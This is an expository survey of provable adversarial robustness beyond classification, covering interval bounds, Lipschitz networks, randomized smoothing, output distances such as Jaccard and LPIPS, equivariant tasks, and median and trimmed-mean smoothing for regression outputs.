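# Provable adversarial robustness beyond classification: certifying boxes, segmentation maps, images, text and probability distributions

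## Robustness certificates for classifiers, and why they stopped there

A robustness certificate is a proof that, for one particular input to a neural network, no change within a stated set, usually all changes below a stated size, can move the output by more than a stated amount. Researchers developed certificates in response to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, chosen deliberately, that make a trained network give a very different output. In the textbook case, an attacker shifts the pixels of a photograph by amounts too small to see, and the network's answer changes from "cat" to "fire truck". The attacker chooses these shifts using the network's gradients, which give the direction to change each pixel to increase the network's error fastest. Random noise of the same size hardly ever changes the answer.

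Most certificates are for classifiers, networks that pick one label from a fixed list, and they require the label to stay exactly the same. But many networks return a transcript, an outline of an organ or a whole image, and adversarial perturbations work on those networks too.

### Attacks on outputs that are not labels

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, a network that turns recorded speech into text. They took 100 recordings and picked ten wrong transcriptions for each at random. For every one, they found a perturbation that made the network output exactly the chosen phrase. On average the added sound was 31 decibels quieter than the recording, roughly the gap between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The attack assumed full knowledge of the network and fed it the sound file directly, rather than playing it through a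 loudspeaker.

Medical imaging has the same problem. Some networks reconstruct a picture from fewer scanner measurements than a full image would need. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction*, searched for small perturbations that change such reconstructions as much as possible. With one MRI network, an invisible change produced false structures that a clinician would find hard to dismiss as errors. An older method without a neural network stayed stable even under the largest perturbation in that test, so the measurements did not cause the instability.

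Segmentation networks assign a class, such as "road" or "person", to every pixel. Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, attacked a normally trained network that classified 93.4% of pixels correctly. Changing each colour value by at most one step out of 255 reduced its accuracy to 4.9%. Its mean intersection over union (the area that predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes) fell from 77.2% to 0.6%. Newer models, such as SAM3 and its variants, segment whatever object a user names in words. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, built a single perturbation that works against these models across different videos and prompts. With text prompts, it cut the average score of three such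 models on video from about 70% to below 5%.

### What a certificate adds to a defence

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answer on the attacked inputs. This often helps a good deal, but it cannot guarantee that an attack nobody has tried will fail.

*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a recent example from speech recognition. Four adversarially trained versions of the recogniser Whisper-small kept the word error rate on English speech between about 6% and 39% under five known attacks. A new attack raised it to between 67% and 71%. It alters an internal representation of the speech and then resynthesises the audio, whereas the older attacks mostly add noise to the recording. A certificate for small additive noise would not have covered the new attack either,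 because a certificate covers only the perturbations it is defined for.

Even within a fixed set, testing can mislead. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that is still classified correctly after 200 steps of the standard gradient attack from ten random starting points. An exhaustive search then finds a perturbation of the same permitted size that gets it classified as a "two". Testing is less reliable still for segmentation, because the attack has to flip a hundred thousand pixels at once and a poorly designed one gets stuck. On one of their own adversarially trained models, with perturbations of up to 12/255, Croce and colleagues measured 56.6% pixel accuracy under an earlier attack and 28.1% under their own.

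Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, put the difference as an inequality. Write "loss" for how wrong the network is. Then

loss under the best attack found ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ proved upper bound.

Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side, which may be well below the true value. A certificate requires the right-hand side. Computing the middle term exactly is NP-hard for common networks, so practical methods compute a conservative bound. They may fail to certify a safe input, but they are designed never to certify an unsafe one. "Safe" here means only that the prediction is stable, so if the network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate proves that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood.

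### Three ways to certify a classifier

**Interval bound propagation** replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose every pixel may change by up to ε1, the input radius. Each pixel then has a lower and an upper limit, and the method carries these limits through the network layer by layer. A linear layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b. If the input ranges have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the output ranges have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is W with all minus signs removed. For example, a unit that computes 2a − 3b from two values, each uncertain by 0.1, is uncertain by 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. Most activation functions, the nonlinear steps between linear layers, never decrease as their input grows, so the method only has to apply them to the two ends of each range. The last layer gives a range of possible scores for each class. If the lowest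 possible score for "cat" is above the highest possible score for every other class, the label cannot change.

This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the ranges don't capture how values depend on each other. If two units copy the same pixel and a third subtracts one copy from the other, the result is always zero, yet interval arithmetic gives a range from −2ε1 to 2ε1. This excess width accumulates over many layers, and for an ordinary network the final ranges are usually too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues found that training can make a network's ranges tighter if the bound is part of the objective. Training on the bound alone lowers accuracy on clean inputs, and the current leading methods, including that of Melis and colleagues, combine interval bounds with adversarial examples.

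**Lipschitz-bounded networks** limit sensitivity by design. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. Constants multiply from layer to layer, so a network of layers with constant 1 has a constant of at most 1, while ten layers with constant 2 allow for an amplification of 1,024. Once L is known, the certificate takes a single run of the network. With distances measured as ordinary Euclidean length, the label cannot change within

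(top score − runner-up score) / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because an attacker can lower one score and raise the other at the same time. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, compares two classifiers on one small image. An ordinary network led by 10.2 points but lost the whole lead within a distance of about 0.07. A network with constant 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24. Even a large lead guarantees no robustness unless the constant is known. These guarantees also restrict the architecture. Standard attention layers, the core of today's language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

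**Randomized smoothing** turns any trained network, the base model, into a new classifier, the smoothed model, without modifying the network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the base model, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed model outputs the most frequent label, and the certificate holds only for the smoothed model.

The proof rests on a bound from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let some event, such as "the base model outputs cat", have probability p when the noise is centred on the input x. Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. At any other input within Euclidean distance ε1 of x, the event has probability at least

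Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε1/σ).

The formula comes from the event of probability p whose probability falls most when the centre of the noise moves. Cohen and colleagues show that this event is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement. The problem therefore has one dimension. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) beyond x, the attacker moves the centre ε1 closer to it, and dividing the remaining distance by σ gives the formula. Since some classifier behaves exactly like this half-space, nobody can improve the bound without knowing more about the base model.

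If p = 0.9 and ε1/σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, and Φ(1.28 − 0.5) = Φ(0.78), which by coincidence is also about 0.78. So if 90% of noisy copies are classified as "cat", at least 78% still are after the worst perturbation of half a standard deviation. The guaranteed share falls to 61% at a full standard deviation and to 50%, where "cat" could lose its majority, at 1.28σ. In general, the label is safe for every perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and pixel values between 0 and 1, that radius is 0.64. By comparison, a perturbation of size 1 could change one pixel completely, or a thousand pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each.

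The bound assumes nothing about the base model, so smoothing could be used on large networks early. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of a sample of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, when no other certified method had been shown to work on that dataset.

### Deterministic and probabilistic guarantees

Interval bounds and Lipschitz constants give deterministic guarantees, which are true of the input if the arithmetic is sound. Rounding errors in real software can make it unsound.

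Smoothing gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. The bound is a theorem and covers every perturbation within the radius, but nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a lower limit for p with 99.9% confidence. If that limit was not above one half, the procedure abstained. The remaining 0.1% risk comes from unlucky sampling and does not depend on the attacker's skill.

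Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, p could still be below 1, so the largest radius that can be certified at this confidence is about 3.8σ. Certifying a single ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware.

### Why labels and single numbers came first

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) reported that work on provable robustness had mostly kept to classification and to models that output one real number. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) still describes the literature as focused mainly on classifiers, with extensions to regression and reinforcement learning only beginning. Yet the smoothing bound holds for any event that either happens or does not, not just for a classifier's choice of label. The obstacles to extending it beyond classification are deciding what to prove and finding a suitable event.

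Antun and colleagues remark that only one thing can go wrong with a classifier, which is that a small perturbation leads to a wrong class. Requiring that the label not change is therefore sensible and often achievable. The same requirement is neither sensible nor achievable for a bounding box, the rectangle a detector draws around an object. Box coordinates vary continuously with the image, so almost any perturbation moves an edge by some fraction of a pixel, which is too little to matter. Carlini and Wagner make a similar point about speech, where an attacker gains little by turning "test sentence" into "test sentense". A guarantee that forbids such changes would fail on nearly every input for reasons unrelated to safety.

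The vote also fails for more complex outputs, because the formula needs one output with more than half the votes. Given a thousand noisy copies of a photograph, a classifier might return "cat" for 900 of them, but a detector can return a thousand slightly different boxes, each with one vote. For segmentation, suppose a map has 100,000 pixels and noise leaves each pixel's class unchanged 99.99% of the time, independently of the others. The whole map is then unchanged in fewer than one run in 20,000. Real pixels do not err independently, which helps somewhat, but the borders between objects still tend to shift slightly from run to run. For sentences, the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length.

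When the output is a single number, the median can replace the majority vote. Numbers have an order, so "the output is below 7" is a yes-or-no event to which the smoothing bound applies directly. Boxes and sentences have no such order, and averaging is a poor substitute for the vote. If half the noisy runs put a box around a pedestrian on the left and half put one around a pedestrian on the right, the average box encloses the empty road between them, and two sentences have no average at all. Kumar and Goldstein point out that even where an average makes sense, it is sensitive to outliers, since a change in any one sample can shift it.

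The deterministic methods run into a different difficulty. To certify a classifier, they only have to show that the gap between the top score and the runner-up stays positive, but an image output has no such margin. Interval bound propagation can still give a range for each output pixel, and a Lipschitz constant still limits how far the output vector moves, so in a narrow sense both already certify more than labels. But these bounds apply to raw output values, while someone who relies on a detector wants to know how much the box predicted after a perturbation overlaps the original. To answer that from bounds on the coordinates, someone has to choose a measure of overlap and work out what the bounds imply for it.

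## Stating a guarantee for outputs compared by a distance

Once someone has chosen a distance d between outputs, the guarantee fits on one line. For a network f, an input x and an input radius ε1, a certificate supplies an output radius ε2 such that

d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε2 for every x′ within ε1 of x.

Kumar and Goldstein state their certificates in this form, using Euclidean distance between inputs and nearly any distance between outputs. In randomized smoothing, f is the smoothed model.

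Classification is the special case in which d is 0 if two labels agree and 1 if they differ. Because d takes no other values, any ε2 below 1 means the label cannot change, while ε2 = 1 allows every label. For any distance with a maximum, a certificate whose ε2 reaches that maximum holds whatever the output is, so it guarantees nothing.

The inequality bounds the distance between each perturbed output and the clean one. Two perturbed outputs can be farther apart, up to 2ε2, if they move away from the clean output in opposite directions.

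Lipschitz constants fit the same scheme. Brau and colleagues define them between any two spaces that have distances, and a network with constant L satisfies the inequality with ε2 = L·ε1 at every input. A classifier that outputs labels has no finite L unless it always gives the same label, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close while their labels are at distance 1. Lipschitz certificates for classifiers therefore use the scores that determine the label.

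### Distances for regions, images, text and probabilities

For boxes and other regions, the usual choice is the **Jaccard distance**, one minus intersection over union:

d(A, B) = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

If a box of 10 by 10 pixels slides one pixel to the right, its old and new positions share 90 pixels and together cover 110, so the distance between them is 1 − 90/110, or about 0.18. For a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the same slide gives a distance of only about 0.02. A given ε2 therefore allows a large object to move further than a small one, which is often what a user wants. Boxes that do not overlap are at distance 1, however far apart they are.

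The **image total variation distance** is computed by subtracting one image from the other, pixel by pixel, and adding up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels of the result. Suppose two images are single rows of four pixels and differ only in the second pixel, by 0.1. Subtracting gives (0, 0.1, 0, 0). The neighbouring differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, so the distance is 0.2. If the right half is brighter by 0.1, subtracting gives (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1) and the distance is only 0.1, although twice as many pixels have changed. Brightening the entire row by the same amount gives a distance of zero.

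Larger images can have larger distances, so a certified value means little without its scale. For CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, Kumar and Goldstein give a maximum distance of 5,766, but their formula allows twice as much. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the difference between two images has values from −1 to 1, and neighbouring values can differ by 2. This happens throughout the difference between two opposite checkerboards, which gives a distance of 11,532.

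Pixel values and the differences between neighbouring pixels don't follow human vision closely. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, note that blurring an image changes it a great deal to the eye but only slightly in Euclidean distance. They collected 484,000 human judgments, mostly about which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. The internal activations of image-recognition networks matched these judgments much better than the classical formulas did.

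LPIPS is the **perceptual distance** that grew out of this work. *E-LPIPS* (2019) describes the calculation. LPIPS feeds both images through a recognition network and, at each position in several layers, scales the list of activations to length 1. It multiplies each scaled activation by a weight fitted to human judgments and sums the squared differences between the two images. It then averages over positions and sums over layers. For example, suppose there is one layer with one position and two activations, which are (3, 4) for the first image and (4, 3) for the second. Scaled to length 1, these become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). With weights of 1 and 0.5, the distance is 0.2² + (0.5 × 0.2)² = 0.05.

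A certificate stated in LPIPS has the same flaws as LPIPS. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, rescored a standard set of distorted images at 512 pixels instead of 256, and the rank correlation between one version of LPIPS and human scores fell from 0.757 to 0.661. The same ε2 may therefore correspond to different visible changes at different resolutions. Learned distances can also be attacked, as *LipSim* (2023) shows for DreamSim, another learned distance. *LipSim* proposes a replacement built on a Lipschitz network. If an attacker can make the measured distance disagree with what people see, a certificate stated in that distance still bounds the change in activations but may not bound the visible change.

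For text, the **edit distance** is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) describes an equivalent version that pads the strings with blank symbols until they line up, then counts only substitutions. Adding two blanks in front of "normal" lines it up with "abnormal", and substituting those blanks gives a distance of 2. The distance between "tumour" and "tumor" is 1, and the meaning is the same. But changing "normal" to "abnormal" in a radiology report reverses the finding, so a small edit distance is weak evidence that the meaning is unchanged. Counting whole words instead of characters gives the numerator of the word error rate used in speech recognition.

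The last distance compares probability distributions, such as a language model's probabilities for the next word. The **statistical total variation distance** is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For a finite list of outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences in each outcome's probability. Suppose a model gives "yes", "no" and "maybe" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and a perturbation changes them to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The absolute differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the distance is 0.2. The probability of "yes" changes by this amount, and no event's probability changes by more.

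This distance differs from the image distance of the same name. If the three probabilities above were a row of pixels, subtracting would give (0.2, −0.1, −0.1) and an image total variation distance of 0.3. Listing "yes" in the middle would raise the image distance to 0.6, because each pixel would have different neighbours, but the statistical distance would stay at 0.2. Kumar and Goldstein use "total variation distance" to mean the image version, which they measured on reconstructed digits and photographs. Those results don't apply to probability distributions.

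### Which properties of a distance a proof needs

Mathematicians reserve the word "metric" for a distance that satisfies four conditions, which Wang, Popordanoska and colleagues (2023), in *Dice Semimetric Losses*, list as follows:

- d(a, a) = 0, so every object is at distance zero from itself.
- d(a, b) > 0 whenever a and b differ.
- d(a, b) = d(b, a), which is symmetry.
- d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), the triangle inequality, by which a detour through b is never shorter than the direct route.

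Kumar and Goldstein's proofs assume only that the distance is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. The triangle inequality matters most because it is often hard to compare the clean output with a perturbed one directly, but easier to show that both are close to some third output. The triangle inequality then bounds the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs.

A distance that is zero for some pairs of different objects, but meets the other conditions, is a pseudometric. The image total variation distance is one, because it is zero between an image and a uniformly brighter copy. The proofs still work for pseudometrics, but ε2 = 0 no longer means that the output is unchanged. Some distances are asymmetric, such as the word error rate, which divides by the length of the reference transcript. They are easy to make symmetric by taking the larger of the values in the two directions,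 or their sum.

The Jaccard distance is a metric. Its triangle inequality is not obvious, but *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (2016) gives two short proofs and lists earlier ones. *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (2026) describes Kosub's generalisation to positive weights. A developer could, for example, give more weight to the pixels near a tumour's edge, and the inequality would still hold.

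A close relative fails. Medical imaging prefers the Dice score, which divides twice the shared area by the sum of the two areas. Let A be one pixel, C a different pixel, and B the two together. One minus the Dice score is 1 between A and C, which share nothing, but only 1/3 from A to B and 1/3 from B to C. The detour costs 2/3 and the direct route 1. (For the Jaccard distance, each leg of the detour is 1/2, and the inequality just holds.)

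Such distances often satisfy a relaxed triangle inequality,

d(a, c) ≤ γ · (d(a, b) + d(b, c)),

for some constant γ above 1. The example shows that Dice needs a γ of at least 3/2, and combining the Jaccard inequality with the conversion formula below shows that 3/2 is always enough. Squared distances need γ = 2. On a line, the points 0, 1 and 2 give squared distances of 1 and 1 for the two steps but 4 for the whole, and no other arrangement is worse, because (s + t)² is never more than 2(s² + t²). LPIPS is a sum of squares, so it falls under this rule. So does the cosine distance, which is half the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors scaled to length 1. Center smoothing, Kumar and Goldstein's procedure, still works with a relaxed inequality but certifies a larger output radius.

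That cost is sometimes avoidable. Wang and colleagues give the exact conversion

1 − Dice = J / (2 − J), where J is the Jaccard distance.

Anyone who wants a Dice guarantee can therefore certify the Jaccard distance, which needs no γ, and convert the result. A Jaccard radius of 0.2 becomes a Dice radius of 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11. Similarly, the square root of LPIPS is a Euclidean distance between weighted activations, so it obeys the exact triangle inequality. Squaring a bound on the root gives a bound on LPIPS.

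A certificate has to cover inputs that an attacker chooses, so it needs a constant γ that is proved for all triples, not just checked on data. Saini and colleagues' perceptual distance is the sum of a Euclidean part and a cosine part. On 171.4 million triples of images, the Euclidean part never violated the triangle inequality, as the theory predicts. The full distance violated it in at most 107 triples per million, and never by more than 3.6%. Such rare, small violations hardly matter for ranking images by quality. For a certificate that uses this distance, γ = 2 is safe, because the cosine part satisfies the inequality with that constant and the Euclidean part needs a smaller one.

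Human judgments of similarity may not form a metric. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more like a red square or a blue circle, and the answer depends on whether colour or shape matters more at that moment. So a distance that satisfied every condition a proof could use might still sometimes differ from human judgments.

### Stability and accuracy

Like a classifier's certificate, this guarantee concerns stability (closeness to the clean output) and not accuracy (closeness to the truth). A detector that always draws the same box in the middle of the picture is perfectly stable, with ε2 = 0 for any ε1, and useless. The triangle inequality connects the two notions. If y is the true answer, then

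d(f(x′), y) ≤ d(f(x′), f(x)) + d(f(x), y) ≤ ε2 + clean error.

Suppose a predicted box is at Jaccard distance 0.15 from the true box and the certificate gives ε2 = 0.2. By the triangle inequality, the predicted box is at most 0.35 from the true box after any permitted perturbation, so their intersection over union is at least 0.65. The inequality also gives a lower bound, so a box predicted from the clean input that is 0.5 from the true box stays at least 0.3 from it. With a relaxed triangle inequality, the upper bound becomes γ times the sum of the two distances.

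This sum affects how to interpret reported "certified accuracy". In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) certified a smoothed model that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. They counted a prediction as certifiably accurate if it was within 10° of the truth and the certificate guaranteed, at 90% confidence, that a perturbation within the input radius would change it by no more than 10°. At a radius of 0.15, their best method achieved this on 95 of 100 test images. Because the two tolerances add up, a prediction counted as accurate could still be 20° wrong after a perturbation. Clean predictions certified at that radius were off by 3.9° on average, so their average worst-case error was at most 13.9°.

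It also matters which clean output the certificate refers to, because a smoothed model's clean output usually differs a little from its base model's. Zhang and Frank criticise earlier regression certificates for bounding the distance between the smoothed model's perturbed output and the base model's clean output, when the user sees only the smoothed model. If every smoothed output within the input radius, including the one at x itself, lies within ε2 of the base model's clean output, then by the triangle inequality the smoothed outputs all lie within 2ε2 of the smoothed model's own clean output. The mismatch can therefore loosen the bound by up to a factor of two, which can easily make a useful bound useless.

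### Fixing the budget or fixing the damage

The definition has two radii, and a user can fix either one and ask for the other. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) give a definition for each choice. They start from a score h, such as pixel accuracy, that is higher when the network does better.

The **worst-case performance** at budget ε1 measures how bad the result can get under a given attack budget. It is the lowest value of h(f(x′), y) over all x′ within ε1 of x. The **generalized robustness radius** measures how large a budget an attacker needs to do a given amount of damage. It is the smallest budget at which some perturbed input meets a degradation objective, which is a yes-or-no condition on the score. The condition can be absolute, such as "pixel accuracy is below 80%", or relative, such as "accuracy is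 less than half its clean value".

Kumar and Goldstein fix the budget and compute ε2. A classifier's certified radius instead fixes the damage as a changed label and gives the budget. Zhang and Frank also compute the budget, with the damage fixed at a shift of 10°. Massena and colleagues observe that most work on segmentation attacks and defences has fixed the budget. Whichever quantity is fixed, a certificate gives a lower bound on the other, either the score or the budget the attacker needs.

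Both definitions compare the output with the truth y, which is unknown when the network is in use. Massena and colleagues therefore also define a stability score, which replaces y with the network's clean output and measures the share of pixels whose class stays the same. One minus this score is a distance between segmentation maps, so a worst-case performance of 1 − ε2 at budget ε1 amounts to the (ε1, ε2) guarantee for that distance.

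Their example from medicine is a network that outlines polyps, growths in the bowel, in endoscope images. The score is based on the false negative rate, the share of polyp pixels that the network misses. They certified that this rate stays at or below 61% for a budget of 0.1 in Euclidean distance, and at or below 87% for 0.3. Conversely, raising the rate to 85% takes a budget of at least 0.563 on average. Both the 87% bound at 0.3 and this larger budget for 85% can hold because they are averages over many images, although for a single image they would have to agree. For example, if one image fails at a budget of 0.1 and another at 1.0, the average budget needed is 0.55, but half the images have failed at 0.3. A guarantee for each patient therefore requires the individual values.

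### When the right answer moves with the input

Everything above assumes that the correct output stays the same when the input changes, which is false for some tasks. For example, if a network predicts the force on each atom of a molecule from the atoms' positions, rotating the molecule by 90° also rotates the correct forces by 90°. Such a task is equivariant, meaning that transforming the input transforms the correct output in a matching way. If g is the transformation and y is the true function, then y(g·x) = g·y(x).

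Schuchardt and colleagues show why the ordinary definition fails here. If the force on an atom is (1, 0) and the molecule rotates a quarter-turn anticlockwise, the correct force becomes (0, 1). The Euclidean distance between the two is 1.41, so by the ordinary definition even a perfect model's output has changed drastically. A model that ignored the rotation and still output (1, 0) would count as perfectly robust, even though its prediction would be wrong.

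An obvious repair is to rotate the new output until it fits the old one as closely as possible, and only then measure the distance. But this is too lenient. A model that turned the force the wrong way, to (0, −1), would also score zero, because some rotation always brings that arrow back to (1, 0). Schuchardt and colleagues instead undo the particular transformation that was applied to the input. Their definition requires

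d(f(x), g⁻¹·f(g·x′)) ≤ ε2 for every x′ within ε1 of x and every transformation g of the task,

where g⁻¹ is the reverse of g. With the quarter-turn undone, the correct answer (0, 1) becomes (1, 0), at distance 0. The model that ignored the rotation is at distance 1.41 and the one that turned the wrong way at distance 2.

Distances between inputs need a similar correction, since rotating a molecule or reordering its atoms can change every number in the input without changing the molecule. Schuchardt and colleagues align two inputs as closely as possible before measuring the distance between them, which gives the minimum over g of the ordinary distance between x and g·x′. Free alignment is appropriate for inputs because two inputs that differ only by such a transformation represent the same object. The paper derives this formula from three requirements: the distance must not change under the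 task's transformations, must never exceed the original distance, and must otherwise be as large as possible. For graphs, where relabelling the nodes changes nothing, the formula gives the graph edit distance, the number of edges that must be added or removed to make two graphs match.

The relevant transformations depend on the task. Rotation is harmless when a network outlines cell nuclei, but turning a handwritten 6 upside down makes it a 9.

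If the model has the same symmetries as the task, the new inequality reduces to the ordinary one, because f(g·x′) = g·f(x′) and undoing g gives back f(x′). This avoids proving the new inequality directly, which looks much harder because it has to hold for every rotation as well as every small perturbation, and even computing the graph edit distance is NP-hard. Existing certificates for such models therefore cover far more inputs than they were designed for. With randomized smoothing, the noise and the rule for combining outputs must also preserve the symmetry. Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction does so for rotations, as does center smoothing when rotations leave the output distance unchanged.

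Schuchardt and colleagues applied this to DimeNet++, a network that predicts molecular forces, on eight datasets with one molecule each. Its average test errors were between 0.19 and 0.74 kcal/mol/Å. For perturbations of up to 2 femtometres, the average certified change in the forces was 2 to 13 times smaller than those errors. But 2 femtometres is only about a fifty-thousandth of the length of a carbon–hydrogen bond, so the certificate covers rotations of any size but almost no change in the molecule's shape.

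## Certifying numbers and vectors: mean and percentile smoothing

When a network outputs a single number, the distance between two outputs is their difference. Randomized smoothing needs a rule for combining many noisy outputs into one number, and the obvious choices are the mean and the median. The bound that certifies a classifier's label also certifies both, but the guarantees differ greatly in strength.

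Suppose a network predicts the horizontal position of an object's edge, in pixels from 0 to 1000. On noisy copies of one image, its outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 500 and standard deviation 5. The attacker may change the image by up to half the noise's standard deviation σ, so ε1/σ = 0.5.

### The mean of a bounded output

Mean smoothing returns g(x), the average of the base model's outputs on noisy copies of x. The certificate requires a known range for those outputs, from l to u. Rescale each output to lie between 0 and 1, and use it as the chance that a biased coin lands heads. "Heads" is a yes-or-no event, and its overall probability is the rescaled mean, p = (g(x) − l)/(u − l). The smoothing bound limits how far this probability can move, and undoing the rescaling gives

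l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε1/σ) ≤ g(x′) ≤ l + (u − l)·Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε1/σ).

In the example p = 0.5, so Φ⁻¹(p) = 0 and the limits are 1000·Φ(−0.5) and 1000·Φ(0.5), or about 308 and 692. The noisy outputs almost always lie between 480 and 520, yet the guarantee allows a shift of 192 pixels. Guaranteeing a shift of at most 2.5 pixels would require ε1 to be below about 0.006σ.

The bound is this loose because the formula uses the mean of the outputs but not their spread. A network that output 0 on half the noisy copies and 1000 on the other half would have the same mean, and an attacker might be able to move that network's mean to 692.

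Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, point out that the bound also depends on where in the range the mean lies. For an edge at 50, the limits are about 16 and 126, an interval less than a third as wide as the one for an edge at 500. Objects in the middle of the picture therefore get the worst guarantees, solely because of their position. If the outputs have no known range, there is no guarantee, because very rare outputs can dominate a mean. If one noisy copy in a million gives an output of a billion, it adds 1,000 to the average.

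### The percentile lemma

Chiang and colleagues use the median instead of the mean. They developed the method for object detectors, but their lemma applies to any numerical output and does not require known bounds on that output. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) defines "regression smoothing" as taking the median.

Let q(p, x) be the p-th percentile at x, the value that a fraction p of the noisy outputs do not exceed. For every x′ within ε1 of x,

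q(p₋, x) ≤ q(p, x′) ≤ q(p₊, x), where p₋ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε1/σ) and p₊ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε1/σ).

To prove the upper limit, fix the threshold t = q(p₊, x). At x, the output is at most t with probability at least p₊. The smoothing bound implies that this probability is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₊) − ε1/σ) = p at x′, so the p-th percentile there cannot exceed t. The lower limit follows in the same way from the event "the output is at least t".

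For the median, p = 0.5 and Φ⁻¹(p) = 0, so the median at x′ lies between the percentiles Φ(−ε1/σ) and Φ(ε1/σ) of the outputs at x. In the example, these are roughly the 31st and 69th percentiles, with values of 497.5 and 502.5. The guaranteed interval is 5 pixels wide, compared with 383 for the mean.

A few extreme outputs have little effect on the median. If the network fails on 10% of the noisy copies and outputs 0, the mean drops to 450, but the median only drops to 499.3, with a guaranteed interval from 496.3 to 502.0. If it fails on 35%, however, the 31st percentile is 0, so the interval runs from 0 to about 500. The mean would then have the tighter guarantee, from 170 to 518. The median is the better choice when the outputs near the middle of the distribution are close together, as they usually are for a good network under moderate noise.

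In practice, the percentiles must be estimated by sampling. Chiang and colleagues sort the outputs from n noisy copies and choose one slightly further out than the percentile they need. The binomial distribution determines how much further, because each output independently falls below the true percentile with a known probability. They used 2,000 copies and 99.999% confidence. This would move the upper limit in the example from the 1,383rd smallest output to roughly the 1,470th, or from 502.5 to about 503.1. The margin is valid for any number of samples and any distribution of outputs.

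### Counting acceptable outputs

Another approach is to decide in advance which outputs are acceptable and count how often they occur. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024) introduced it in *RS-Reg*. The user chooses an accepted range and a required probability P. Let p_A be the probability that the output on a noisy copy of x is in the range. Rearranging the smoothing bound shows that a noisy run on the perturbed input is still acceptable with probability at least P for every perturbation up to

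ε1 = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

The radius is 0.80σ when p_A = 0.95 and P = 0.8. When P = 0.5, it reduces to the classifier's radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as the two classes.

That guarantee is for a single noisy run. *RS-Reg* also certifies averages of many runs, but only for bounded outputs, and if the assumed output range is too wide, the average can have a smaller certified radius than a single run. Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024) removed the need for bounded outputs in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*. Their procedure sorts the n outputs, discards a fraction α from each end and averages the rest. Setting α = 0 gives the mean, and setting α near 0.5 gives nearly the median.

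The proof depends on how many outputs are unacceptable. If at most αn are, trimming removes them all, even when they are all at the same end. The remaining outputs lie inside the accepted range, and so does their average. For example, if each run is acceptable with probability 0.9, and the procedure takes 50 runs and trims 20% from each end, the result is acceptable with probability 0.99. A single run would need a success rate of 0.99 to match that, so trimming adds about 1.04σ to the radius.

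Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues tested the method on DSAC\*, a system that estimates a camera's position from a photograph. In three outdoor scenes, with tolerances of 1 or 5 metres, trimming reduced the certified median error at every perturbation size tested. Some badly lit or obstructed photographs got no certificate. They estimated p_A from 100 samples at only 75% confidence, so the guarantees are much weaker than those for classifiers, which commonly use 99.9%.

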